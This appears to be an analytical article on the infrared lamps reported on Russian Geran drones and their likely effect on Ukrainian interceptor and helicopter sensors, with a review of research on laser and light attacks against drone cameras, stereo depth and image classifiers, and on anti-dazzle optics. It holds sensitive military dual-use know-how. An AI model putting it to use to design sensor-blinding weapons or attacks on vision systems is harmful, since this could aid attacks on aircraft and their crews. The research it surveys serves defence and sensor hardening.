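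Fenix Insight's undated bulletin *Infrared dazzlers on Geran OWA-UAVs* is better evidence that this was more than a one-off. It reports infrared lights on the wingtip fences of some recently crashed Geran-2s and jet-powered Geran-3s. The Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, as relayed by Gazeta.ru's *«Герани» научились отгонять дроны-перехватчики ВСУ* (2026), put the lamps on the fins at the drone's sides, facing backwards. These descriptions are consistent, because a Shahed has no separate tail and its fins are at the wingtips.

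Rossiyskaya Gazeta also wrote that the lamp emits a powerful flash when an interceptor comes close. This would require an operator or onboard system to detect the interceptor first, which is feasible because Ukrainska Pravda reported in November 2025 that more and more Russian drones had rear-view cameras. But Fenix Insight could not tell from wrecks whether the lamps stay on throughout the flight, are switched on by an operator or respond to an attack automatically.

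### Against the cameras of interceptor drones

Beskrestnov says the lamp blinds interceptors, and the direction it faces supports his explanation. Interceptor drones usually approach from behind, as the Polish business site Forsal.pl notes, so a backward-facing lamp shines straight at them.

Whether the lamp blinds an interceptor depends on the interceptor's camera. Typical infrared LEDs emit near-infrared light, which could wash out part of the picture from an unfiltered silicon camera working at the high sensitivity it needs at night. A long-wave thermal camera should not register the light at all, as Militarnyi points out about the thermal cameras on Ukrainian interceptors.

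Interceptors were already using thermal cameras before the lamps became publicly known. The Aviationist (2025) observed that videos of two Sting interceptions, released on 30 November and 1 December 2025, were both infrared. The Sting with a thermal camera that The EurAsian Times described shot down its target later in December. To such a camera, the lamp would appear as a faintly warm spot on a target that already has a hot engine.

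Several outlets claimed the opposite. Lenta.ru repeated Rossiyskaya Gazeta's argument that interceptors search with thermal cameras and are drawn to the hot engine at the tail, so the flash throws them off course. According to prm.ua's *Russia found a way to blind air defenses* (2026), Beskrestnov thinks the light produces a strong glow in both thermal imagers and night-vision cameras, but Ukrainska Pravda's quotes from him don't mention thermal imagers. Thanh Vinh's *Russia equips Shahed drones with infrared blinding devices to counter interceptor UAVs* (2026) described a device for saturating thermal sensors.

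The error most likely comes from the word "infrared", which covers both the light just beyond red and the heat radiation that a thermal camera records, at wavelengths roughly ten times longer. The claim could be true only if the module were something other than a near-infrared lamp, such as a strongly heated element. None of these outlets gives a measured spectrum, so nobody can rule that out completely, but the reports contain no evidence of it.

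Rossiyskaya Gazeta's other claim, that the flash can put an interceptor's sensors out of action, is hard to believe even if the sensor is a silicon camera. A hypothetical lamp that sends 10 watts of light into a cone 60 degrees wide would deliver about 0.12 watts per square metre at 10 m. Direct sunlight delivers around 1,000 watts per square metre, thousands of times more, and small cameras survive a glimpse of the Sun.

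Temporary dazzle needs much less light. From 70 m away, the same lamp is roughly as bright as the full Moon, which leaves a patch of glare in a night camera's picture but does not usually obscure the whole frame. At 7 m the lamp would be a hundred times brighter, and the glare could well fill the frame. An interceptor closing at 28 m/s travels from 70 m to impact in two and a half seconds and covers the last 7 m in a quarter of a second. A lamp ten times as strong would roughly triple both distances.

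So on these assumptions, the glare is worst when the interceptor has little steering left to do. If the Geran flies straight, an interceptor that relies on prediction will still arrive in the right place. If the Geran turns with a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s² for the full two and a half seconds, it ends up about 6 m from the predicted position, and an interceptor that has to collide with it would miss. The lamp would therefore work best on a drone that also manoeuvres.

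The glare also reveals the drone's position, so a pilot who can see nothing else can fly towards it, a crude form of home-on-jam. If the lamp is at the tip of a wing with a 2.5 m span, the interceptor would come within about 1.25 m of the drone's centreline, close enough for a warhead that detonates near its target.

### Against helicopter crews

Militarnyi thinks the lamps are meant mainly to target the pilots of Ukrainian helicopters that hunt drones at night. The blog post *Blinding the Hunters* (2026) gives the same explanation and mentions interceptors with simple infrared sensors only as another possible target.

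Night-vision goggles amplify faint light. Incoming photons knock electrons out of a light-sensitive layer, a plate full of microscopic channels multiplies the electrons, and these light up a small screen in front of the eye. In modern goggles, the layer responds to wavelengths up to about 0.9 micrometres, including part of the near-infrared. A bright lamp produces a halo on the screen and may cause the goggles to reduce amplification, which darkens the rest of the view.

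The bands therefore match, but how well the lamp would work is uncertain. Militarnyi writes that older goggles could fail completely, while third-generation models and some slightly older ones have built-in protection, and that only field use will show the effect. This protection limits the overload but doesn't remove the halo around the lamp, so a gunner might still find it harder to make out the drone.

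Russia has reason to worry about helicopters. Militarnyi quotes Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, as saying in September 2025 that helicopters "sometimes" shoot down up to 40% of the drones in their areas, depending on the weather. According to ArmyInform's *R-60 Missile on a “Geran”* (2025), Ukrainian military intelligence reported in December that a Geran-2 had been fitted with an R-60 air-to-air missile, intended mainly for use against the helicopters and aircraft that intercept drones.

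The weak point of this explanation is the helicopter's position. The Aviationist describes helicopters bringing drones down with door guns, which fire sideways. A helicopter firing this way flies more or less alongside its target, where a backward-facing lamp would send it much less light. The lamp might still dazzle the crew as they catch up from behind, or when they are alongside if its beam is very wide.

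A video has also linked the lamps with helicopters. 360.ru's *Камикадзе с прожектором. Как российские «Герани» научили ослеплять зенитные ракеты* describes a clip from the Telegram channel Voennaya Khronika that shows a drone, a Ukrainian helicopter and blinking lights at the drone's stern. The Russian wording can mean that the drone is chasing the helicopter or the reverse. The channel took the lights as a hint that a future version would blind anti-aircraft missiles, but it had no official confirmation. Blinking lights alone don't show that anyone was blinded, and most heat-seeking missiles detect much longer wavelengths than a near-infrared LED emits.

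Yuri Knutov, a historian of Russia's air defence forces, told 360.ru that such a lamp could work against devices that emit infrared light themselves but would be expensive and ineffective against passive ones. He also pointed out that the lamp reveals its position. His conclusion holds for thermal cameras, but not for all passive devices. A near-infrared lamp can dazzle night-vision goggles, which are also passive, because they detect the wavelengths it emits.

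Measuring the lamp's wavelength would help to distinguish between the two explanations. A lamp that emitted only between 0.9 micrometres and the upper limit of silicon's sensitivity would disturb an unfiltered camera but barely affect night-vision goggles. A lamp that emitted below 0.9 micrometres would affect both, so its wavelength would not settle the question.

### A beacon, or simply a light

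Ukrainska Pravda reported that Beskrestnov, in comments under his Facebook post, also suggested the lamp might turn the drone into a "beacon" for other drones with cameras. A following drone with an unfiltered silicon camera could see the lamp at night from far behind, and the lamp's position at the back is as suitable for this as for dazzling.

Russia was certainly experimenting with drones that work together. Ukrainska Pravda had earlier reported radio modems that linked Shaheds and smaller Gerbera drones into a network. CEPA, a Washington policy institute, mentions a recovered Geran-2 with an infrared camera and an Nvidia computer board, and takes this as a sign of experiments with visual navigation or automatic target recognition. If the camera was thermal, it could have followed the engine of the drone in front but not a near-infrared beacon. The radio network also weakens the case for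 a beacon, because drones that can exchange positions have less need to see one another.

A lamp used as a beacon has to stay on or blink for as long as other drones are following it, while a dazzler can remain dark until an interceptor approaches. A recovered control circuit, or a long video from a suitable camera, could show which use the lamps have. Finding several lamp-equipped drones on one route with no camera drones behind them would be evidence against the beacon explanation.

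The lamps may also simply help the drones' own cameras see in the dark, an explanation the commentators do not discuss. This is the normal use of infrared spotlights, and these drones increasingly carried cameras to watch for interceptors. The hypothetical lamp above would light an approaching interceptor at 70 m about as well as a full Moon. That might be enough for a sensitive silicon camera to detect the interceptor and for the operator to start a turn. The picture that dev.ua describes came from footage of a drone with a top-view camera, which fits this idea, though a backward-facing lamp would be most useful to a backward-facing camera.

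### The flash from a Ukrainian bomber

Ukraine may have had the idea first. Forsal.pl describes footage published in December 2025 in which a small piloted attack drone pursues a "Baba Yaga", a large Ukrainian bomber drone with several rotors. The bomber emits a strong infrared flash, the attacker can no longer aim, and the bomber survives. Forsal.pl suggests that Russia may have borrowed the technique for its Gerans, but offers no evidence beyond the order of events.

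If the account is accurate, the clip shows a flash followed by a failed attack. It can't show that the flash caused the failure, because such attacks also fail through pilot error or a lost radio link. If half of them fail anyway, a single failure after a flash would happen by chance half the time, but ten in a row would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. Both sides also choose which videos to release, and a clip of a Geran flashing its lamp and then exploding would be less likely to appear.

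The attacker's own video would be more informative. If the picture turned white at the moment of the flash, that would prove that the lamp shone in the camera's band and overwhelmed it. Even this would be weak evidence about Gerans, because small attack drones often carry inexpensive silicon cameras, while a Sting with a thermal camera would not detect the flash.

### Six drones shot down over the Dnipro

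Two weeks after Beskrestnov's post, the Ukrainian military news agency ArmyInform reported in *Cameras and infrared spotlights didn't help* (2026) that interceptor crews of the 39th Coastal Defense Brigade had destroyed six Shaheds trying to cross the Dnipro, some of them fitted with infrared spotlights. The drones also had operators, and cameras facing up and down to spot interceptors early. ArmyInform attributes the result to the crews' tactics but doesn't describe them.

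This proves that a lamp does not make a Geran safe, but lamps may still help. ArmyInform doesn't report how many drones had lamps, how many of those got through, or how many interceptors the brigade used. A fair comparison would need far more cases. If interceptors hit ordinary Gerans 50% of the time and Gerans with lamps 40% of the time, a study would need nearly 400 attempts against each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

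No public interception statistics separate drones with lamps from drones without them, and the lamps' effect can't be inferred from the totals. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* (2026) reports that, according to Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, interceptors had doubled their Shahed kills since the start of 2026. Ukraine had more than doubled the number of interceptors it fielded over the same period, so kills per interceptor may have dropped slightly. Lamps could have contributed to such a drop, but so could faster targets or less experienced crews.

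### Other countermeasures since January

Later reports on how Gerans resist interceptors mostly cover other devices. In May 2026, according to Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian official told Business Insider that Shaheds were carrying radio jammers meant to suppress interceptor drones, though he would not call this a "super innovation". In August, Lenta.ru's *Ослепляющие противника антенны «Герани» показали на фото* (2026) reported on "blinding" antennas on a Geran. The antennas belong to a radio jammer, so the headline is not evidence that the lamps had spread. A jammer that breaks the video link has an advantage over a lamp because the pilot loses the picture whatever band the camera uses.

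There is no comparable public record of Russia giving up the lamps, or of an interceptor manufacturer changing a camera because of them. Stings had thermal cameras before the lamps appeared, so those cameras were not a response to them.

Beskrestnov expects Russia to rely on speed and forecasts that Ukrainian interceptors will soon be 90% effective, according to dev.ua's *All the enemy's bets will be on speed*. Defence Industry Europe's *Ukraine’s defence intelligence details Russia’s new Geran-4 jet-powered strike drone* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence describes the Geran-4, which Russia first used in combat in May 2026, as a countermeasure to interceptor drones. *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* (Altman, 2026) reports that the Geran-4 evades cheap interceptors through speed and altitude. However, its jet engine produces a much hotter exhaust, which a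 near-infrared lamp cannot hide from a thermal camera.

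## Light beams against the cameras of commercial drones

Much of the public evidence about beams aimed at flying cameras comes from experiments on commercial drones, because researchers can buy one, fly it towards a light and record what it does, which they can't easily do with a missile. The results may not apply to interceptors, since commercial drones often carry software that prevents collisions and many interceptors are designed to hit their targets.

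### Hand-aimed lasers in the field

The Royal Military Academy in Brussels, which tested false targets against missile seekers, has also tested lasers on drones. *Assessing laser dazzling effects on UAV cameras and collision avoidance* (Goyvaerts, Földes and colleagues, 2024) presents first results from the laboratory and from field tests with commercially available drones. The scenarios included surveillance, attacks and obstacle avoidance.

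In the first two scenarios, the laser mainly has to spoil the video that the pilot watches or the drone records. In the third, it has to disturb the drone's collision-avoidance sensors, which may make the drone stop or swerve without a command from the pilot.

Goyvaerts and colleagues tried these scenarios outdoors. Their public abstract refers to "potential vulnerabilities" but doesn't give ranges, drone models or how often a drone lost its target or hit an obstacle. Their keywords include first-person view (FPV) drones, whose pilots fly by live video, as most interceptor pilots do.

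Trevithick and Rogoway (2024), in *Laser Dazzlers For Defending Tanks Against Marauding Drones Are An Untapped Countermeasure*, argue that such drones should be easy to disrupt because they fly so fast that a brief loss of the picture can send them off course. They cite the effects of radio jamming on video links and a 2019 case in which protesters in Chile pointed lasers at a drone, but neither is a controlled test of a dazzler. They add that many commercial drones have a fail-safe that makes them fly home when sensors fail. This would end an attack, but it is little evidence of how a dazzler would affect a weapon without that fail-safe.

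### Keeping the beam on a moving lens

In the Brussels field tests, the laser sat either on a hand-held weapon frame or on a tripod with a camera, and a person tracked the drone by hand. The abstract doesn't include how well this worked, but the aim has to be precise. A lens 1 cm wide at a distance of 100 m spans a tenth of a milliradian, or about six thousandths of a degree. If the operator's aim wobbles by one milliradian, the centre of the beam moves 10 cm at that distance. A wider beam tolerates more wobble, but doubling its width cuts the light entering the lens to a quarter.

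*Laser-based drone vision disruption with a real-time tracking system for privacy preservation* (Kuantama, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an automatic two-axis tracker that uses a depth-sensing camera and a neural network to find a drone and then its camera. When the drone's camera is too small to detect, a program predicts its position from the drone's position. The system located drone cameras up to 5 m away and followed drones moving at 2 to 4 m/s. Its largest error was 1.9 cm at close range and 6.2 cm at long range.

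Although these speeds are low, a drone crossing at 4 m/s from 5 m away moves through about 46 degrees per second, nearly the same as an interceptor crossing at 300 km/h from 100 m away. The pointing error is a bigger obstacle than the speed. If the 6.2 cm error occurred at 5 m, the same angular error at 100 m would put the beam 1.2 m off the lens. A beam wide enough to cover that error would be twenty times as wide and spread its light over four hundred times the area.

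Keeping a beam on an interceptor's camera is easier for its target than for a bystander on the ground. An interceptor on a collision course stays in a nearly constant direction as seen from its target, and it keeps its camera pointed there, so a light on the target has little angular motion to follow. The light still has to compensate for the target's own rolling and vibration, and something has to detect the interceptor first. The lamps on Gerans shine into a wide cone, so they don't need aiming, but their light is dimmer than a narrow beam.

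### How two pictures give a distance

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. Each records the same scene from a slightly different place, so a nearby object appears shifted between the two images, while a distant one hardly shifts at all. The distance follows from similar triangles:

distance = focal length × spacing of the lenses / shift

If the focal length is 500 pixels and the lenses are 12 cm apart, an object that shifts by 6 pixels is 10 m away, and one that shifts by 60 pixels is 1 m away.

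Calculating the distance is easy once the software has matched each spot in the left image to the corresponding spot in the right. This step, called stereo matching, works by finding patches with similar brightness, colour and shape. A wrong match gives a wrong distance, even if the images are sharp.

Two lights can cause such a mistake. Suppose both are 10 m away, but one appears brighter in the left image and the other in the right. The software may pair the brightest spot in each image, although the spots come from different lights. If those spots are 60 pixels apart instead of 6, the software reports a nonexistent obstacle 1 m away.

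### Phantom obstacles in front of a drone

*DoubleStar* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2021; peer-reviewed version published by the USENIX Security Symposium, 2022) turned this into an attack on obstacle avoidance. The attack needed no access to the drone's images or software. It used both the bright spots themselves and lens flare, the faint ghosts that appear when light bounces around inside a lens. A ghost appears across the image centre from its light source, and the software can match two ghosts as readily as two spots. Modern lens coatings suppress most of these reflections, but a green ghost remained.

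The team tested one drone, the DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2, and two stereo cameras sold for robots and other autonomous machines. An attempt on the drone counted as a success if the false obstacle appeared closer than 6 m, the distance at which obstacle avoidance activates. For the stereo cameras, an attempt succeeded if any false nearby object appeared in the depth map.

| Device | Light | Greatest distance from the lights | What counted |
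|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2 | Night | 13 m | False obstacle nearer than 6 m |
| DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2 | Day | 7 m | False obstacle nearer than 6 m |
| DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2 | Night | 15 m | Any false depth |
| DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2 | Day | 8 m | Any false depth |
| ZED stereo camera | Day | 11 m | False nearby object in the depth map |
| Intel RealSense D415 | Not given | 10 m | One demonstration, false object at 0.5 m |

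The paper gives no percentage success rates. The team tried each arrangement of the lights three times at each distance and recorded the false depths that appeared, so the ranges show what was possible but give little indication of how reliably the lights worked. The daytime limit is slightly uncertain, because it is given as 7 m in the text, but the measurements include a false obstacle as near as 1 m with the lights 8 m away.

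"Day" meant 4,000 lux, the light of a dull day. Full sunlight is more than twenty times brighter, and Zhou and colleagues list light above 4,000 lux among the conditions in which the attack could fail. In a bright scene the camera shortens its exposure, so the background stays clear and the software has plenty of genuine detail to match. False obstacles were easier to produce at night, even with the lights about 45 degrees to the side. The drone's cameras cover only 30 degrees to each side, but lights outside the picture still produced ghosts in it.

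The drone reacted to these obstacles as it would to a wall. In one flight test, with the lights 7 m away, it stopped and hovered while the pilot was still pushing the stick forward, because obstacle avoidance overrides the pilot. In another, it drifted off its path while automatically following a person. (*FlyTrap (2025)* describes an attack on this kind of following that uses a patterned umbrella instead of light.) The attack with lights worked in rain, snow and a 20 mph wind, but the drone flew at only 1 m/s and 2 to 3 m above the ground. According to the paper, the attack can fail at high speed or high altitude, partly because a person had to keep the lights aimed at the drone.

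In a separate simulation, the researchers controlled the drone in more elaborate ways, pushing it sideways or shaking it back and forth. They did this by inserting false depth data directly between the simulated sensors and the flight software. The simulation therefore tested how the software responds to a false obstacle, but assumed that the light can produce one at the right place and time.

Zhou and colleagues found the same matching error in three neural networks that estimate stereo depth. Given attacked images, all three produced false obstacles from the bright spots, but AANet removed the ghosts, perhaps by smoothing them out.

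### Lidar and other repairs

DoubleStar considered several defences, but few were convincing. Polarising film didn't remove the directly injected light. A lens hood blocks some light from outside the field of view but not light from a lamp in front of the camera, and it narrows the view. The false obstacle also remained in every trial of a RealSense function that projects an infrared pattern and combines it with the stereo images, probably because the lights washed the pattern out. DoubleStar described adding lidar and using software to look for overexposed spots as more promising, but tested neither.

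In the Michigan State University article *This simple trick makes drones hallucinate*, Davenport (2022) reported that the team was working with the drone's manufacturer. Qiben Yan, who led the project, expected that better software would not be very hard to write. Davenport doesn't say what changes reached customers. Davenport also gives the attack's range as "dozens of yards", well beyond the 15 m in the paper.

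DJI has since released its first drone with a forward-facing lidar, which it promotes as an aid to flying at night, according to PetaPixel's *The DJI Air 3S is a Dual-Camera Drone With a Bigger Sensor* (2024). Lidar measures distance by timing its own laser pulses, so it does not produce the false distance that two bright spots can create in a stereo camera pair. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) describes how a drone can compare camera and lidar geometry and reject corrupted images before they reach the flight controller, but it also reports that such defences have significant limits in real conditions. A drone that brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle would still brake for a false one.

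Stereo matching has also been attacked without aiming lamps at the camera. In *DepthVanish* (2025), printed patches disturbed a commercial depth camera, but the errors were smaller than in digital tests. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes a scratch in front of one lens of a stereo camera. Where the scratch caused a streak in the image, the camera measured a surface at about 2 m instead of 21 m. The clear view through the other lens did not correct the error, but an attacker would have to reach the lens before the flight.

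### Stripes in a camera that reads row by row

Most inexpensive cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the rows of an image one after another, while a global shutter exposes them all at once. With a rolling shutter, a short flash brightens only the rows collecting light at that moment, so the picture shows a horizontal stripe.

The width of the stripe depends largely on the camera's exposure time. If a sensor starts a new row every 30 microseconds and each row collects light for 3 milliseconds, about 100 rows are exposed at any instant, and a very short flash brightens them all. In sunshine the exposure might fall to 0.3 milliseconds, and the same flash would brighten only about 10 rows.

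Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin'*, used a laser to produce stripes in images from all seven rolling-shutter cameras they tried, including home security cameras and a phone, but not in images from a global-shutter camera. For a partly simulated test of object detection, the team recorded the laser stripes in the dark and laid them over clips from driving and surveillance videos, making about 7 million altered frames. The stripes hid up to 90% of the objects that SSD, a fast detector, would otherwise have found, and up to 65% for the slower and more accurate Faster R-CNN. Narrow, closely spaced stripes were the most effective at hiding small objects.

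Stripes are also harder to detect than a flood of light. A simple check that compares successive frames, tuned to raise no false alarms, caught every blinding attack but, in the worst case, less than 7% of the stripe attacks.

### A coffee mug in the dark

*Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks* (Stein and Stern, 2023) examines whether a light could produce such stripes without people nearby noticing it. The eye averages brightness over a much longer time than a camera row does, so very short flashes can disturb the camera while appearing faint to a person.

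Their simulations added computed stripes to pictures of various objects and ran the altered pictures through ResNet50, a widely used network that assigns an image one of 1,000 labels. The stripes caused a wrong label in 90% of cases on average. This was a white-box attack, because the researchers optimised the pattern against the same network. They optimised it over many possible starting times because the flashes were not synchronised with the camera.

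The physical experiment was much narrower, using one coffee mug, one laptop camera and a laser beside the mug in a dark room. Over 254 trials, the network gave the wrong label 85% of the time, rising to about 98% with longer flashes. That is enough trials to estimate the rate fairly precisely for that mug in that room, but the experiment did not test other objects, other cameras or daylight.

The paper bases its claim that people would not notice the light on a model of the eye, and reports no test with observers. According to the model, the light in the 85% test would be invisible to anyone more than 5 degrees from the camera's axis. For the stronger effect, the angle grew to 15 degrees. The stripes are more effective in a dark room because no other light competes with them, but a person would also notice a faint light most easily there.

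ResNet50 only had to classify the main object. An interceptor's detector also has to locate it, so an 85% failure rate in classifying a mug can't be used to estimate the failure rate in locating a drone.

*Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a later study of the timing, explains that stripes roll through the picture when the light's flicker and the camera's readout don't match, and that they must stay in place for a stable deception. Keeping them there is difficult even with a fixed sign, and a flying target also moves within the image.

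Flashing light can also disrupt cameras that use high dynamic range (HDR), which combines several exposures into one picture. HDR was designed for strong light and can cope with a steady beam. In a small test in *SoK* (2024), a review of camera security in autonomous vehicles, a laser shining from just below a stop sign made a detector miss the sign. With HDR switched on, the detector found the sign with almost its usual confidence.

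Light that changes between exposures can disrupt cameras that merge several exposures into one picture. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) directed pulsed light at eight camera platforms and found that merging the mismatched exposures could darken the picture instead of brightening it. Half the frames from one recent phone became extremely dark. The effect varied between cameras, and in simulation it was strongest in dim light, at short distance and with the beam pointed almost straight at the lens. A program that discarded the odd exposure before merging detected all 756 corrupted cases in a controlled night-time test without rejecting a clean one. The team tested it with its own reconstruction software, not inside a commercial camera.

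### A fast interceptor with one camera

False stereo depth is the result least likely to carry over to interceptors. Proportional navigation can work from the target's direction alone, and stereo would measure range poorly at an interceptor's distances. With lenses 12 cm apart and the 0.55 milliradian pixels of the earlier example, a target shifts between the two views by less than half a pixel at 500 m and by only about 4 pixels at 50 m.

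More important, DoubleStar worked because the drone was programmed to stop for obstacles. An interceptor that stopped whenever something appeared in front of it could never hit its target. According to DroneDJ, even DJI's Mavic 4 Pro disables its forward lidar and obstacle avoidance in Sport mode, the setting for fast flight.

Lens flare can also deceive a single camera. Zhou and colleagues describe GhostImage, an earlier attack that used lens-flare ghosts to make an image classifier detect objects that were not there. The attack required pixel-level aiming, and they found it harder against lenses with ordinary anti-reflection coatings. On an approaching interceptor, the ghost would also have to keep looking like a drone as the camera turned.

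The ranges in these experiments depend on the lamps and lasers the researchers used, and a stronger source would reach further. If the interference began only 13 m away, an interceptor closing at 28 m/s would reach its target in less than half a second. In that time, a target swerving at 5 m/s² would move about half a metre from its predicted position.

Stripes are more relevant to interceptors because they can work on a drone that has neither stereo depth nor a collision-avoidance reflex. Cheap interceptors may have rolling shutters, and their small onboard computers are better suited to fast detectors like the one that lost most objects in Köhler's simulation. But rolling shutters also skew fast-moving objects, so designers have another reason to pay for a global shutter. With a global shutter, the flashes cause ordinary glare, and a long-wave thermal camera would not register a visible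 laser at all.

The published percentages are also based on single frames, while a tracker combines many. If stripes made a detector fail in 85% of frames, independently from one frame to the next, a detector running at 30 frames per second would still make four or five correct detections per second on average, and a tracking filter can usually bridge such short gaps. Slowly rolling stripes could disrupt tracking more, because they might cover a distant target for many frames in a row. A pilot flying by video may still recognise the drone's outline between the stripes.

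An event camera outputs changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames, so a flashing light would not leave stripes across rows of an image. *ODD-SEC* (2026) tested one for detecting drones with the Sun in its field of view, and detection became worse but remained possible. However, the Sun is a steady source, and a flashing lamp would trigger a stream of events in the pixels that view it.

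## Optics and image reconstruction that protect a camera from dazzle

A camera's designer can block the dazzling light, collect less of it, add a second camera that responds to other wavelengths, or spread the light over many pixels and repair the picture with software. Each method reduces the light or detail that an interceptor needs to find its target, or adds weight or delay.

### Filters, and a laser that got through

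The simplest protection is a filter that blocks the laser's wavelength and passes the rest of the band. Manufacturers express its strength as optical density. A density of 3 lets through a thousandth of the light, and a density of 6 a millionth. In *Research on laser protection at the Fraunhofer IOSB*, Ritt, Walter and Eberle consider conventional filters adequate if the laser's wavelength is known, as it typically is in a laboratory. An interceptor's designer usually has to guess it, and a camera that blocks every likely wavelength gets little light from the scene. The lamps on Gerans may be an exception, because engineers can measure the wavelength of a lamp from a wreck. But if the lamp emits over much of the near-infrared, the filter also removes light that a silicon camera needs at night.

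A filter that blocks a laser's wavelength may not stop the laser from dazzling a camera. *Non-linear laser dazzling an off-band filtered mid-infrared imager* (2024) describes an experiment at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels in which researchers shone a strong mid-wave laser into a thermal camera. A wheel between the camera's telescope and detector held two filters that passed only wavelengths other than the laser's. The laser still dazzled the camera, most strongly through the filter whose passband was closest to the laser's wavelength.

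The abstract describes this as counterintuitive and gives no cause. Leakage could explain part of it. If a laser is a million times too bright for a pixel and the filter passes one part in 100,000, the pixel still receives ten times too much light. Filters also tend to block least well near their passband, which fits the difference between the two. But leakage is proportional to the laser's power, and the title describes the effect as non-linear. The laser may also have warmed the filter, which would then emit mid-wave radiation. Whatever the cause, an optical density measured with a weak beam does not guarantee protection against a strong one.

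### Shorter exposures

Shortening the exposure can reduce dazzle even when the laser's wavelength is unknown. *Mitigation of laser dazzle effects on a mid-wave infrared thermal imager* (2019) describes a test in which a dazzled thermal camera recorded 100 frames per second while cycling through four exposure times. The dazzled area shrank as the exposure got shorter, though background contrast probably fell too. The same effect may not occur in every sensor, since Muller and colleagues found signs of the opposite in the imager they tested.

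Reducing the exposure makes a drone harder to distinguish from the sky because light arrives randomly. A pixel that collects n electrons on average varies by about √n from one exposure to the next. In the earlier example, a sky pixel collects 6,000 electrons and a drone pixel 3,000, so the difference is about 39 times the noise. At a hundredth of the exposure, they collect 60 and 30, and the difference is only about 4 times the noise, before including noise from the electronics.

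An interceptor could cycle through exposure times as the Brussels camera did, using the long exposures for the background and the short ones for the area near the glare. With four exposure times at 100 frames per second, it would use each one 25 times a second.

### A second band

A laser emits a narrow range of wavelengths, so a camera that splits its band between several sensors can lose one and keep the others. An ordinary colour camera does this badly because its red, green and blue filters overlap, so a strong green laser also saturates the red and blue pixels. Ritt, Schwarz and Eberle (2019) built a camera that separates its channels several orders of magnitude better than an ordinary colour camera. A dazzling laser mainly affects the channel that transmits its wavelength and has little or no effect on the others, depending on the laser's power. Software can drop the saturated pixels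 and build the picture from the remaining channels.

The camera needs several sensors and the optics to divide the light between them, all of which must be kept aligned. Each sensor gets only part of the light, and an attacker with one laser per channel could still dazzle the whole camera.

A cruder version of the same idea is to use two cameras in widely separated bands, as some interceptors, such as the LITAVR, already do. A long-wave thermal camera beside the daylight one is probably the best protection available against the kind of near-infrared lamp that Russia appears to have put on Gerans. The second camera adds weight and cost, and an automatic detector needs training on thermal images as well as ordinary ones.

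### Spreading the light

An ordinary lens concentrates light from a distant laser onto a few pixels. A phase mask, which is a transparent plate of uneven thickness next to the lens, prevents this by delaying some parts of the light more than others. The waves then no longer reinforce one another at a single point, so the energy spreads across a broad pattern. The mask needs no power and doesn't have to be triggered, so it works from the first instant of a pulse.

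In *Learning to See Through Dazzle* (2024), Peng, Fleet and colleagues at the Rochester Institute of Technology and the US Naval Research Laboratory combined such a mask with a neural network that repairs the picture. Their mask spreads a spot about 4 pixels wide over many hundreds of pixels, which cuts the peak brightness by a factor of about a thousand. A laser at a thousand times the saturation limit then only just saturates the brightest pixel. A laser at a million times the limit, roughly where silicon sensors begin to risk permanent damage, still exceeds that limit a thousandfold behind the mask, so the sensor survives but part of the picture is lost.

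The mask also blurs the scene, because it spreads the light from every point in the same way:

recorded image = (scene + laser) ∗ h + noise, cut off at the saturation limit

Here h is the mask's point spread function, and ∗ denotes convolution, which replaces every point with a copy of h. A clear sky keeps its brightness because each pixel gains about as much light from its neighbours as it loses to them, but a small drone fades into its surroundings.

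Software that knows h can undo much of this. It treats the picture as a sum of waves, from broad shading to fine stripes, and for each wave the mask passes some fraction H of the original contrast. A standard method, Wiener deconvolution, restores the contrast by

restored = recorded × H / (H² + n)

where n is the ratio of noise power to signal power. (H is in general a complex number, which changes the formula slightly.) Suppose the mask passes a tenth of the contrast, so H = 0.1. If n is 0.0001, the formula recovers 99% of the original contrast. If n is 0.01, it recovers only half. Fine detail usually has little power to begin with, so noise does it the most harm.

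### A network in three steps

Deconvolution can't recover saturated pixels because their true values are lost. Peng and colleagues therefore placed deconvolution between two generative adversarial networks (GANs) and called the result a sandwich GAN, or SGAN. A GAN trains a generator, which produces images, against a discriminator, which learns to distinguish them from real ones.

The first generator fills in the area the laser saturated and reduces noise. It also extends the picture beyond its edges, because the mask spreads some light from objects near the border beyond the sensor. The deconvolution step then sharpens 16 filtered versions of the picture, and the second generator merges them into the final image. The team trained a basic version (SGAN-B), an enhanced version (SGAN-E) and a version that also works on the image's frequencies to recover fine detail (SGAN-F).

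All the training data was simulated. The researchers took 11,000 photographs of varied subjects, converted them to greyscale and set aside 1,000 for testing. For each training picture, the program chose a laser strength between zero and two million times saturation, along with an angle, a scene brightness and a noise level, then computed what the masked camera would record. Because it chose strengths uniformly, only about one picture in 200 had a laser weaker than 10,000 times saturation.

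The team compared its networks with 11 existing restoration methods, trained for the same task. Three were GANs, two combined deconvolution with a network, and six turned the damaged image directly into a clean one. All of them worked on masked images, so the scores don't show whether a masked camera does better than a plain one with a short exposure.

### A million in simulation, ten thousand in the laboratory

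The simulated test used 1,000 scenes at seven laser strengths, from no laser to a million times saturation. The laboratory test used one scene, photographed once without a laser and once with a laser at about 10,000 times saturation. A programmable optical device stood in for the mask, and both the laser and the scene lighting were red.

The table gives two of the paper's six measures. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is 10 × log₁₀(1/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A PSNR of 28 decibels (dB) means a typical error of about 4% of full brightness, and 22 dB means about 8%. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local patterns, and identical images score 1.

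| Method | PSNR, simulation | PSNR, laboratory | SSIM, simulation | SSIM, laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGAN-F | 27.67 dB | 22.13 dB | 0.869 | 0.641 |
| SGAN-E | 26.71 dB | 24.80 dB | 0.865 | 0.670 |
| SGAN-B | 24.77 dB | 26.03 dB | 0.798 | 0.795 |
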